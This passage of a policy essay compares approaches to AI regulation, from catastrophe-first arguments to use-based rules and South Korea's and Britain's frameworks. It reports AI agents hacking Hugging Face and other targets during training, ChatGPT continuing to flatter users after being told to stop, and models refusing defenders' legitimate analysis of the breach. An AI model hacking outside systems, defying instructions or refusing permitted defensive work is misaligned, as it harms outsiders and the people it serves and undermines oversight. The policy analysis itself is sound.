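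The lead-time argument is that governments may run out of time to prepare if they wait for conclusive evidence of catastrophic risk. A legislature can respond to a chatbot scandal within a session, but an international agreement to limit AI development would need ways to check compliance, trained inspectors and extensive diplomacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen make a related case for delay in Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo says that putting off superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Larsen wants its development to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than the single year he fears it could take.

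### How a portfolio could dilute the task

People who put catastrophe first object to treating AI risks like an investment portfolio, where gains in one place can offset losses in another, because no improvement in hiring or credit could make up for extinction. They fear that if preventing catastrophe is one item among a dozen, a government will complete the easier items, report good progress, and leave the most important one undone.

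Soares sees the same danger in wording. He objects to the phrase "emerging risks" in a statement by AI employees because an official may take it to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while the signatories may mean machines that replace humanity. He is also scornful of "security measures" and "oversight". He thinks neither would restrain AI systems that had begun to improve themselves rapidly, so listing them makes the problem look more manageable than it is.

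This argument counts against much of the frontier law described earlier, as well as against broad portfolios. If Soares is right, safety frameworks and quarterly reports distract from securing the ability to stop. But his position would be hard to apply in a legislature, because it offers little to officials who can get a reporting law passed this year and have no prospect of a treaty. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Soares's fears, considers security and oversight necessary but insufficient, and would use agreement on them to win support for further measures.

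### The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

The statement Soares was criticising, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. In the text, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option to slow down, but competitive pressure discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and the tools for doing so together don't exist. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

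The statement's signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They also don't rank catastrophe above unfair hiring or unsafe chatbots, which the statement doesn't mention. The statement supports the argument from lead time without committing them to the full catastrophe-first position. Some signatories go further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race in which survival requires coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, writes that the world may urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, so it is prudent to build the means for one in advance.

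It is easy to read too much into the signatures. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind unit. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The AI Daily Brief stresses that the signatories were individual employees, not corporations. That makes the statement somewhat harder to read as corporate lobbying, though many signatories presumably have a financial stake in their employers.

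Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its headline why no company slows down first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone held back. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development might need to be paced so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. He also said the incident had forced his company to pause its training.

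Calls for a slowdown continued in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared a safety standard.

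In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the country's three strongest state frontier laws urged AI companies to work together, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. This is a striking admission from people who had just passed frontier laws. A government can learn from required disclosures and incident reports that development is moving too fast, but these measures don't slow it down.

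Pacing also complicates the argument about capture. Slowing down would cost the companies revenue, which suggests that the people asking for it are sincere. But an agreement among leading companies to slow down could also protect their lead over competitors, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, lists antitrust among the obstacles. The statement asks the government only to support work on the tools, and leaves open who would control their use. Public control would remove some of the worry, provided the companies didn't write the rules.

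### An expected-harm calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to compare the two rankings. Suppose current AI systems will do $100 billion of harm in a country over ten years, with injuries and lost opportunities converted into money. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has probability *p* over the same ten years. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the expected harm from catastrophe is *p* × $10 trillion.

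If *p* is 1%, the two expected harms are equal. If *p* is 0.1%, the expected harm from catastrophe is $10 billion, a tenth of the harm from current systems. If *p* is 10%, it is $1 trillion, ten times the harm from current systems. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore rank the risks in opposite orders if they disagree about *p*, which nobody can measure.

Even if legislators agreed on a ranking, they couldn't use it alone to decide how to spend their money. They would need to know how much harm the next unit of effort on each risk would prevent (its marginal benefit). Suppose they have $30 million to spend in blocks of $10 million. The first block spent on current systems prevents 0.8% of their harm, the second 0.5% and the third 0.3%, because inspectors deal with the easiest cases first. The first block spent on preventing catastrophe removes 1% of the expected harm,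 the second 0.3% and the third 0.1%.

| Block of $10 million | Current systems | Catastrophe, *p* = 0.1% | Catastrophe, *p* = 2% | Catastrophe, *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $800m | $100m | $2,000m | $10,000m |
| Second | $500m | $30m | $600m | $3,000m |
| Third | $300m | $10m | $200m | $1,000m |
| Best use of $30 million | – | All on current systems | Two blocks on catastrophe, one on current systems | All on catastrophe |

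If *p* is 2%, the expected harm from catastrophe is twice that from current systems. A legislature that funded only work on catastrophe would prevent $2.8 billion of expected harm, but it would prevent $3.4 billion if it moved its last block to current systems. On these numbers, a split is better than a strict ranking only when *p* is between 0.3% and 8%.

The range depends heavily on the size of the loss. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be extinction, and who counts the people who would never be born, might value the loss at a thousand times as much. Both limits would then fall by a factor of a thousand, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify spending everything on preventing catastrophe. The Stochastic Parrots statement on the "AI pause" letter objects to this kind of reasoning, which it associates with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be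 a leading moral concern. When the stakes are nearly unlimited, a roughly guessed probability can outweigh any number of documented victims.

The percentages in the example matter as much as *p*. If Soares is right that oversight can't restrain self-improving AI, money spent on oversight prevents almost nothing whatever the value of *p*, and only the means to stop are worth funding. If a frontier law works as a liability shield, it could do more harm than good. A hiring law that employers ignore also prevents little, however many applicants are being harmed.

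The calculation also doesn't show who bears the harm, since it counts a dollar lost by a gig worker the same as any other dollar. Mitchell's argument about people who can't ignore active harms is partly an objection to adding harms up this way.

### How each side answers the other

Defenders of the catastrophe-first view answer the charge of conjecture by arguing that misjudging a risk can do great harm even if the risk has no past victims. Price and Connelly (2023) argue in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, that influential actors in science have to consider the consequences of error, and that the journal had failed to do so. If *Nature* was wrong to dismiss existential risk, the harm could be enormous, whereas taking the risk seriously by mistake would have lost the world some attention and money. This is a good reason to keep discussing the subject, but it doesn't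 help much in choosing between two budgets, because losing attention and money can leave people unprotected.

In *Anticipatory AI ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar suggests limiting speculation to possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and the societies that will use it. An AI agent that attacks a network is clearly within that limit after the events of July 2026. Soares also describes robots building and running factories that eventually cover the continents, a scenario that is much harder to place within the limit.

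Those who put catastrophe first can answer the capture argument by pointing to MIRI, which sells no models and accuses AI companies of downplaying the danger. MIRI's position shows that the fear doesn't come only from company marketing, although a sincere warning can still be useful to a company.

People who put present harms first answer the argument from lead time by disputing that competition forces companies to race. The 2026 signatories describe competitive pressure as acting on their employers from outside, but the Stochastic Parrots statement had argued three years earlier that the race is no "preordained path" and comes from decisions driven by profit. People who hold this view would ask why a company that fears its own product needs a treaty before it can behave responsibly. The prisoner's dilemma is a partial reply, since a company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful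 one. But it doesn't excuse a company from the precautions it could manage alone, and OpenAI's pause shows that a company can hold back on its own, at least for a short time.

Those who put present harms first can also argue that some of these harms are irreversible. A teenager's suicide is irreversible for her and her family, even if society can recover and amend its laws.

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, question the need to choose, because work on current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Soares unintentionally gives an example when he mentions that ChatGPT kept flattering its users after OpenAI had told it to stop. He treats this as a small sign of how poorly developers control their models. Requiring developers to fix that behaviour would protect vulnerable users now and give developers practice in skills they will need later. The overlap is incomplete,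 however, because human review of a rejected job application would do nothing to stop a model from designing a pathogen.

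## The case for regulating uses of AI rather than models

People who agree on which AI risks matter most can still disagree about which stage of an AI product's life to regulate. Advocates of regulating uses think harm depends on what someone does with a model. They would put legal duties on the people and companies that deploy or misuse AI, and leave model training largely unregulated.

### Howard's reply to the frontier proposal

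Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made this case in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay began as a critical review of a draft of the white paper that Anderljung and colleagues published the same month. Howard (2023) describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He qualifies this slightly in a footnote, since he wants developers to think about ethics and impact, but he sees no need to ensure safety at the point of development.

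Howard compares models to computers and to pen and paper. Nobody can build a computer that is useful for writing email but useless for sending blackmail threats, and the law doesn't require anyone to. The law punishes the blackmailer and, he writes, usually holds the toolmaker responsible only if it was negligent or directly contributed to the harm.

He does support some regulation, including rules for high-risk applications, which the European Union was then drafting, and disclosure of how developers built their models and datasets. He would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require safety checks and audits before some connections. He would also secure the things an attacker needs besides a model. For example, if benchtop DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, protecting all of them would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive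 than restricting the world's computers.

Howard's main fear is concentrated power. He argues that if nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, regulators who insist on a guarantee will confine the public to a restricted service while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the model or to spend the roughly $100 million that training one cost at the time. Howard expects that only the very rich and the unscrupulous would then have the most powerful technology.

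This is a strong argument against licences and against bans on publishing a model's parameters, but a much weaker one against a disclosure law like California's SB 53.

### Why a model can't judge how people will use it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the position a more technical basis in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation has the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

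They therefore want the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, to be placed where attackers use a model's output. They accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They also think misuse is much easier to detect afterwards, by looking at hundreds of queries from one account, than by judging each request as it arrives.

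The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The company's staff needed an AI model to analyse the attack, but leading American models refused to process the data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Refusals meant to stop hackers therefore obstructed the victim, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

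*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or where it is used, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Their strongest examples concern misuse by people, and they acknowledge that their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

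*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument for regulating uses into a general view of AI policy. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that regulators are right to emphasise use because the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly from deployment. It allows exceptions, such as transparency requirements for developers. One of its examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The test data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. The tool would have passed a rule that relied on the maker's own tests.

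For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They also consider such limits illegitimate, because a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 held this view and had no commercial interest in the bill.

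These arguments are compatible with rules for current AI systems. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they don't extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Newsom's two objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test them and limit the risks they found. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving two objections that people often treat as one.

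One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He concluded that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", according to the copy of the message archived at Vote Smart.

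His other objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, helped make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

Only the objection about settings supports regulating uses. A legislature could answer the objection about size by extending the same duties to small models with dangerous capabilities, which would mean regulating more models. Some evidence suggests Newsom was right about size. After the Hugging Face breach, Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, told reporters that his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models, according to Geo News.

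Supporters of frontier rules have a fairly good answer to the objection that regulation should depend on where a model is used. A model that sorts a company's mail today can help an attacker tomorrow, so its current use is a poor guide to its danger. This answer is weaker for a model whose capabilities nobody has reason to fear, and Newsom's complaint about regulating basic functions is stronger in that case.

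Fortune (2024) reports that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, and proposed that researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, help design new safeguards. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, selects models by training compute, as SB 1047 did, and applies regardless of where they are used. Its duties are much lighter, which may have mattered more to him than either of these features.

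### Employers, chatbots and attackers out of reach

Rules on uses work well when an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and rejects one. The employer is easy to find, knows what the rankings are for, and can change its procedures. The model's developer doesn't know who is ranking applicants or why. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say developers can't take precautions for every setting in which someone might use a general-purpose model.

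They also warn against making rules on uses too broad. Calling all of hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, because it would cover nearly harmless tasks, such as turning a scanned CV into text, as well as riskier ones, such as deciding whom to reject. Colorado's law avoids much of this problem by covering only technology that materially influences a decision.

No rule on models is needed for the teenager's chatbot either, as long as the law holds the company that runs it responsible. Plaintiffs are already trying to hold such companies responsible without a special statute. DT Next's *Product liability*, an October 2026 editorial, mentions that the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI after he talked with one of its chatbots and killed himself.

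The attack on the hospital's network is harder to address, because the attacker may live abroad or never be identified. Three Harvard researchers suggest sorting AI systems by their risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They borrow from medieval English law, which held owners responsible for dangerous dogs but had wolves hunted down because wolves had no owners. A powerful open model on an unknown attacker's computer is much closer to a wolf, because there is no known owner to hold accountable.

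In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and for payments to experts who find flaws. They concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to go through a slow process of adopting AI before causing harm, and that the American federal government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires. Still, they think limits on developers would achieve little, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

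But a few months could be enough for hospitals to repair the worst flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release might give defenders useful time. They also proposed in their 2024 essay that anyone who hosts a model be required to monitor and report misuse. The host is often the developer, so their position includes some duties on developers, though none that depend on the size of the model.

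### When developers' own agents caused the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, directly testing Howard's claim that development can't be harmful. OpenAI at first said this happened during an internal test of cyber skills. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October that it happened during a training run that lasted from May to July. On either account, rules on deployment did not apply, because OpenAI had not deployed the agents.

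There were other cases. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software components, to suspend new registrations. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents and that OpenAI said it was investigating. It also lists an intrusion into an Australian government website and reported attempts on two American federal bodies. According to *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Google has admitted that its Gemini program hacked three companies. It is less clear whether these later cases all began in training or evaluation.

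The Hugging Face breach did modest harm. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*. He may be right about OpenAI's motives, but Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, several days before OpenAI said anything.

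Howard defines use as making a model part of a system. An agent in training already has tools that let it act on other computers, so the reply that OpenAI was itself the user fits his definition. If OpenAI counts as the user, his claim that unused models do no harm still holds, but his policy conclusion does not, because some uses now happen during development and safety therefore matters at that stage.

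In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They think known methods of AI control (security measures that keep an agent within set limits) would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, as well as liability for what the companies' agents do.

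They have kept the rest of their framework. They point out that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which fits their expectation that dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond.

### Whether ordinary law already binds developers

A developer that harms an outsider during training can be liable for negligence even if no AI statute applies. The injured party must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a recognised injury. A court could ask whether OpenAI isolated its agents properly, watched them closely enough and acted quickly once it knew. OpenAI may have weakened its defence on the last point. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers found warning signs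 from two months earlier, and that OpenAI acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs.

Criminal law fits less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission, and OpenAI can say that no employee meant its agents to attack anyone. The act does let victims sue for some kinds of damage or loss. According to Common Dreams, California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

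By early October 2026, courts had barely begun to apply these laws to AI agents. The Indian Express article *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* describes one week in which a California non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, a Federal Trade Commission investigation became public, and California's attorney general disclosed a subpoena to the company.

Congress might make the law clearer. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Dickinson Wright says could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Meanwhile, one large AI provider has rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms are a problem for rules on uses because they shift the cost of a mistake to a customer who may be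 unable to prevent it. The terms don't protect a developer whose agents escape during training, because there is no customer at that stage to take on the liability.

### What would decide between the two views

The argument depends partly on how much severe harm originates before deployment. If nearly all of it comes from customers and criminals, rules on uses and better defences could address most of it, and frontier rules would add little beyond transparency. The 2026 incidents show that some severe harm originates before deployment, but not how much, because frequent small breaches are weak evidence of where a rare disaster would start. Incident reports that recorded the severity of each harm and the stage at which it began would help, and many advocates of regulating uses already support reporting requirements.

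Whether courts can deter developers also matters. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on isolating its training runs to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. This would spare other people an expected $50 million a year, so a developer that always paid for its accidents would take the precaution. But if victims trace the accident to the developer and win in court only a quarter of the time, the developer would save an expected $12.5 million a year, and it would do better financially to run the risk.

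It can be difficult to trace an AI attack to the company responsible. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it but learned from OpenAI whose agent it was, and researchers connected the RubyGems attack to OpenAI only later. A legislature could make lawsuits easier to win by imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. DT Next's editorial notes that American lawmakers did this in the early days of aviation. Strict liability wouldn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue, so even a system that relied on courts would probably need to require developers to disclose incidents.

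Damages also can't exceed what a company and its insurers can pay, so liability is weakest for the largest losses, which frontier rules are meant to prevent. The October panel discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Insurance would help compensate victims, but it would make developers more careful only if insurers charged careless developers more. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their premiums.

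Florida's attorney general has asked a state judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. The request tests whether a court can act before the harm happens. If the judge agrees, existing law can restrict how models are developed, although the order would be a rule on models rather than on their uses.

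## The case for a single framework for all AI risks

The positions described so far all divide AI law, whether by the size of a loss, its urgency or the stage at which someone could have prevented it. Supporters of a single framework think these divisions are harmful. They argue that a biased hiring tool and an escaped agent result from many of the same failings, such as release before adequate testing and contracts that pass the blame to the customer. They therefore want one body of law to cover both.

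### Attempts to join the two camps

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two camps well before the public quarrels of 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentist" and "futurist" and proposed that they unite around their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) gave each camp a practical reason to follow the other's work. They argued that people who worry about superhuman AI should care about current policy because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect what happens much later. They also suggested that people who work on privacy or bias could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

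An office that collects reports of chatbot injuries would already have staff and legal powers when AI agents started breaking into other companies' networks. But two statutes that shared one reporting office would have the same advantage, so this is a stronger argument for cooperation than for a single law.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that "near-term" and "long-term" merge four separate distinctions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

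| Case | Capability needed | Timing | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair ranking of job applicants | Ordinary | Immediate | Documented | Limited |
| July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | Advanced | Immediate | Documented | Limited |
| Loss of trust in evidence because of deepfakes | Ordinary | Over years | Disputed | Possibly extreme |
| Loss of control over superhuman AI | Beyond current systems | Future | Disputed | Extreme |

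Only the first and last cases fit the usual division into two camps. The deepfake case is a problem for frontier rules because it could end very badly without involving a frontier model. Still, a legislature could accept all four distinctions and write separate laws based on any of them.

A similar argument applies to the word "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as making models robust against deliberate attack and their reasoning easier to interpret. They see AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering, and cite work on aircraft and on the ingredients of medicines. They worry that tying the field to human extinction will drive away researchers who doubt that extinction is likely, and turn them against useful safety measures. If they are right, one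 expert agency could draw on a shared body of methods, though it would still need people who know employment law to judge a hiring tool.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for the camps to work together without settling their argument. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges can agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the principle behind the decision. For example, a trade unionist and someone who fears extinction could both vote for compulsory incident reports. Their different reasons would still make it hard to agree on what counts as an incident. A threshold of 50 deaths would suit the person who fears extinction but be useless to the trade unionist.

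### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the most ambitious argument for joining the two sets of risks. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh describes a second route, in which smaller harms interact for years and weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2040.

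1. Homes fill with internet-connected devices, and criminals break into them. Each identity theft looks like an isolated crime.
2. Attackers link hijacked devices into networks and use AI to direct them against power and communications systems. Each attack is slightly more sophisticated than the one before.
3. Over the same years, deepfakes and personalised propaganda wear down public trust, while automated trading makes markets less stable.
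4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
5. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and the economic damage leads to riots.
6. Distrust and division hamper every attempt to restore order. Governments absorbed in their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

California's frontier statute would cover almost nothing until the fourth step, because most of the early harms fall far below its threshold for a single incident. Many of them also require no frontier model, so developers under the statute would have nothing to assess or report. Even the attack on the grids might fall outside the law if people directed it closely enough. Laws on fraud, data security and deepfakes could each deal with part of the first three steps, but an official enforcing one of them has no particular reason to notice the harms covered by the others.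 Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem".

A frontier rule might still prevent the fourth step if the attackers needed a frontier model and the rule led its developer to test it for attack skills and block their requests. Kasirzadeh's view implies that this would only delay a collapse, because another modest shock could bring down a society that fragile. That is possible, but the scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves the simulations that might support it to later research.

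She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that connected economies can largely recover from a severe shock, which weakens her example. Others may object that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but she doesn't set the thresholds at which a regulator should act, and without them even extensive monitoring would lead to few decisions.

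Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, rather than one regulator. Financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system in much the same way. Her proposal is fairly close to the portfolio that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its main addition is to give someone the job of adding the harms together.

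### South Korea's single statute

South Korea has put duties for frontier AI and for current AI systems into one law. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in the details took effect on 22 January 2026. They combine support for the industry with basic obligations on safety and transparency, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the Act regulates high-impact AI, high-performance AI, and the transparency of generative AI.

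High-impact AI is AI used in sensitive areas, such as health care, nuclear safety, hiring and loan decisions. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the duties of companies that operate it. These companies must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and records of the steps they took to make it safe. They must also "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

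High-performance AI means systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations in total. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on how they do so. Korean officials called these duties a world first for frontier AI. That is true only of individual countries, since the European Union's duties for the largest models began in August 2025 and California's began at the start of January.

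The Act keeps the two sets of duties quite separate. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 32 deals with high-performance systems and Articles 33 to 35 with high-impact ones, and a single system can fall under both. A hiring tool built on a very large model might therefore be subject to both sets. The Act mostly unifies supervision, because the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces all of it. One ministry is better placed than two to notice a pattern across different harms. However, a household device running a small model could escape both sets of duties, as in Kasirzadeh's first step.

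Penalties are light so far. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that the law caps fines at 30 million won per violation, roughly $20,000, and that they don't begin until January 2027. The ministry can already inspect companies and order them to correct violations. It can also suspend a service it considers a safety threat, which matters far more to a large developer than the fine.

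### The British debate on a comprehensive bill

Britain has argued about a single framework for years without adopting one. The Labour government came to office with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models, and described its planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness expected the bill to be too narrow to help with systems like ChatGPT. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a broader bill in 2023. In February 2026 he was still calling for a "cross-cutting" law in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), and in June he asked ministers in the House of Lords for their view of the case for one (Hansard, 2026).

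The most detailed case came in September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, describes British law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators handle some AI harms, but nobody coordinates them, and people are left without redress. The committee also criticises powerful developers for passing liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to find a fault. Because this problem affects both an employer with a biased tool and a hospital that buys an unreliable model, the committee wants duties along the whole supply chain.

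Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes a broad proposed bill. It would tighten the rules on automated decisions, making clear that a person's mere presence in the process doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or deployed them. The bill would also ban the development of AI powerful enough to escape human control. A single independent body would test systems, keep unacceptable ones off the market and order remedies for individuals. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which currently tests models only with the developer's consent.

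The proposed ban on uncontrollable AI comes from a human rights committee and goes well beyond anything in California's frontier law. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence of harm spreading beyond human control. At least as written, the proposal counters the concern that a broad bill must weaken work on catastrophic risks.

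A second parliamentary committee reached some of the same conclusions, though it began with weak controls on developers rather than discrimination and privacy. The Commons business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, as reported in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment. Both committees therefore want a statutory regulator able to block a dangerous system, which is a very good example for Stix and Maas's argument. The agreement doesn't extend to institutional design, however, since the business committee wants its regulator to be separate from the AI Security Institute and has put forward a bill centred on safety and security.

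In its response, the government did not commit to the human rights committee's proposed bill or regulator, or to giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and said it would keep the present framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Britain therefore still relies on existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. According to Hansard, Lord Harper, a minister in the previous Conservative government, defended this arrangement in the June debate. He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply shared principles alongside their duties on growth and innovation.

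### Slow bills and elastic definitions

A comprehensive bill gives every affected industry something to oppose and every ministry a reason to ask for changes. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) argue in *AI & Human Rights* that the proposed British AI Act would take time to draft and implement, so it can't deal with the immediate risks that the committee itself identified. That delay hurts people whom automated decisions are already harming.

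The evidence that narrow AI laws pass faster than broad ones is mixed. Britain's narrow frontier bill has stalled as thoroughly as the broad one. South Korea's broad Act came fully into force before the EU's, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Its modest fines and soft wording on rights assessments may have helped it pass. If so, lawmakers accepted a weaker law to pass a broad one.

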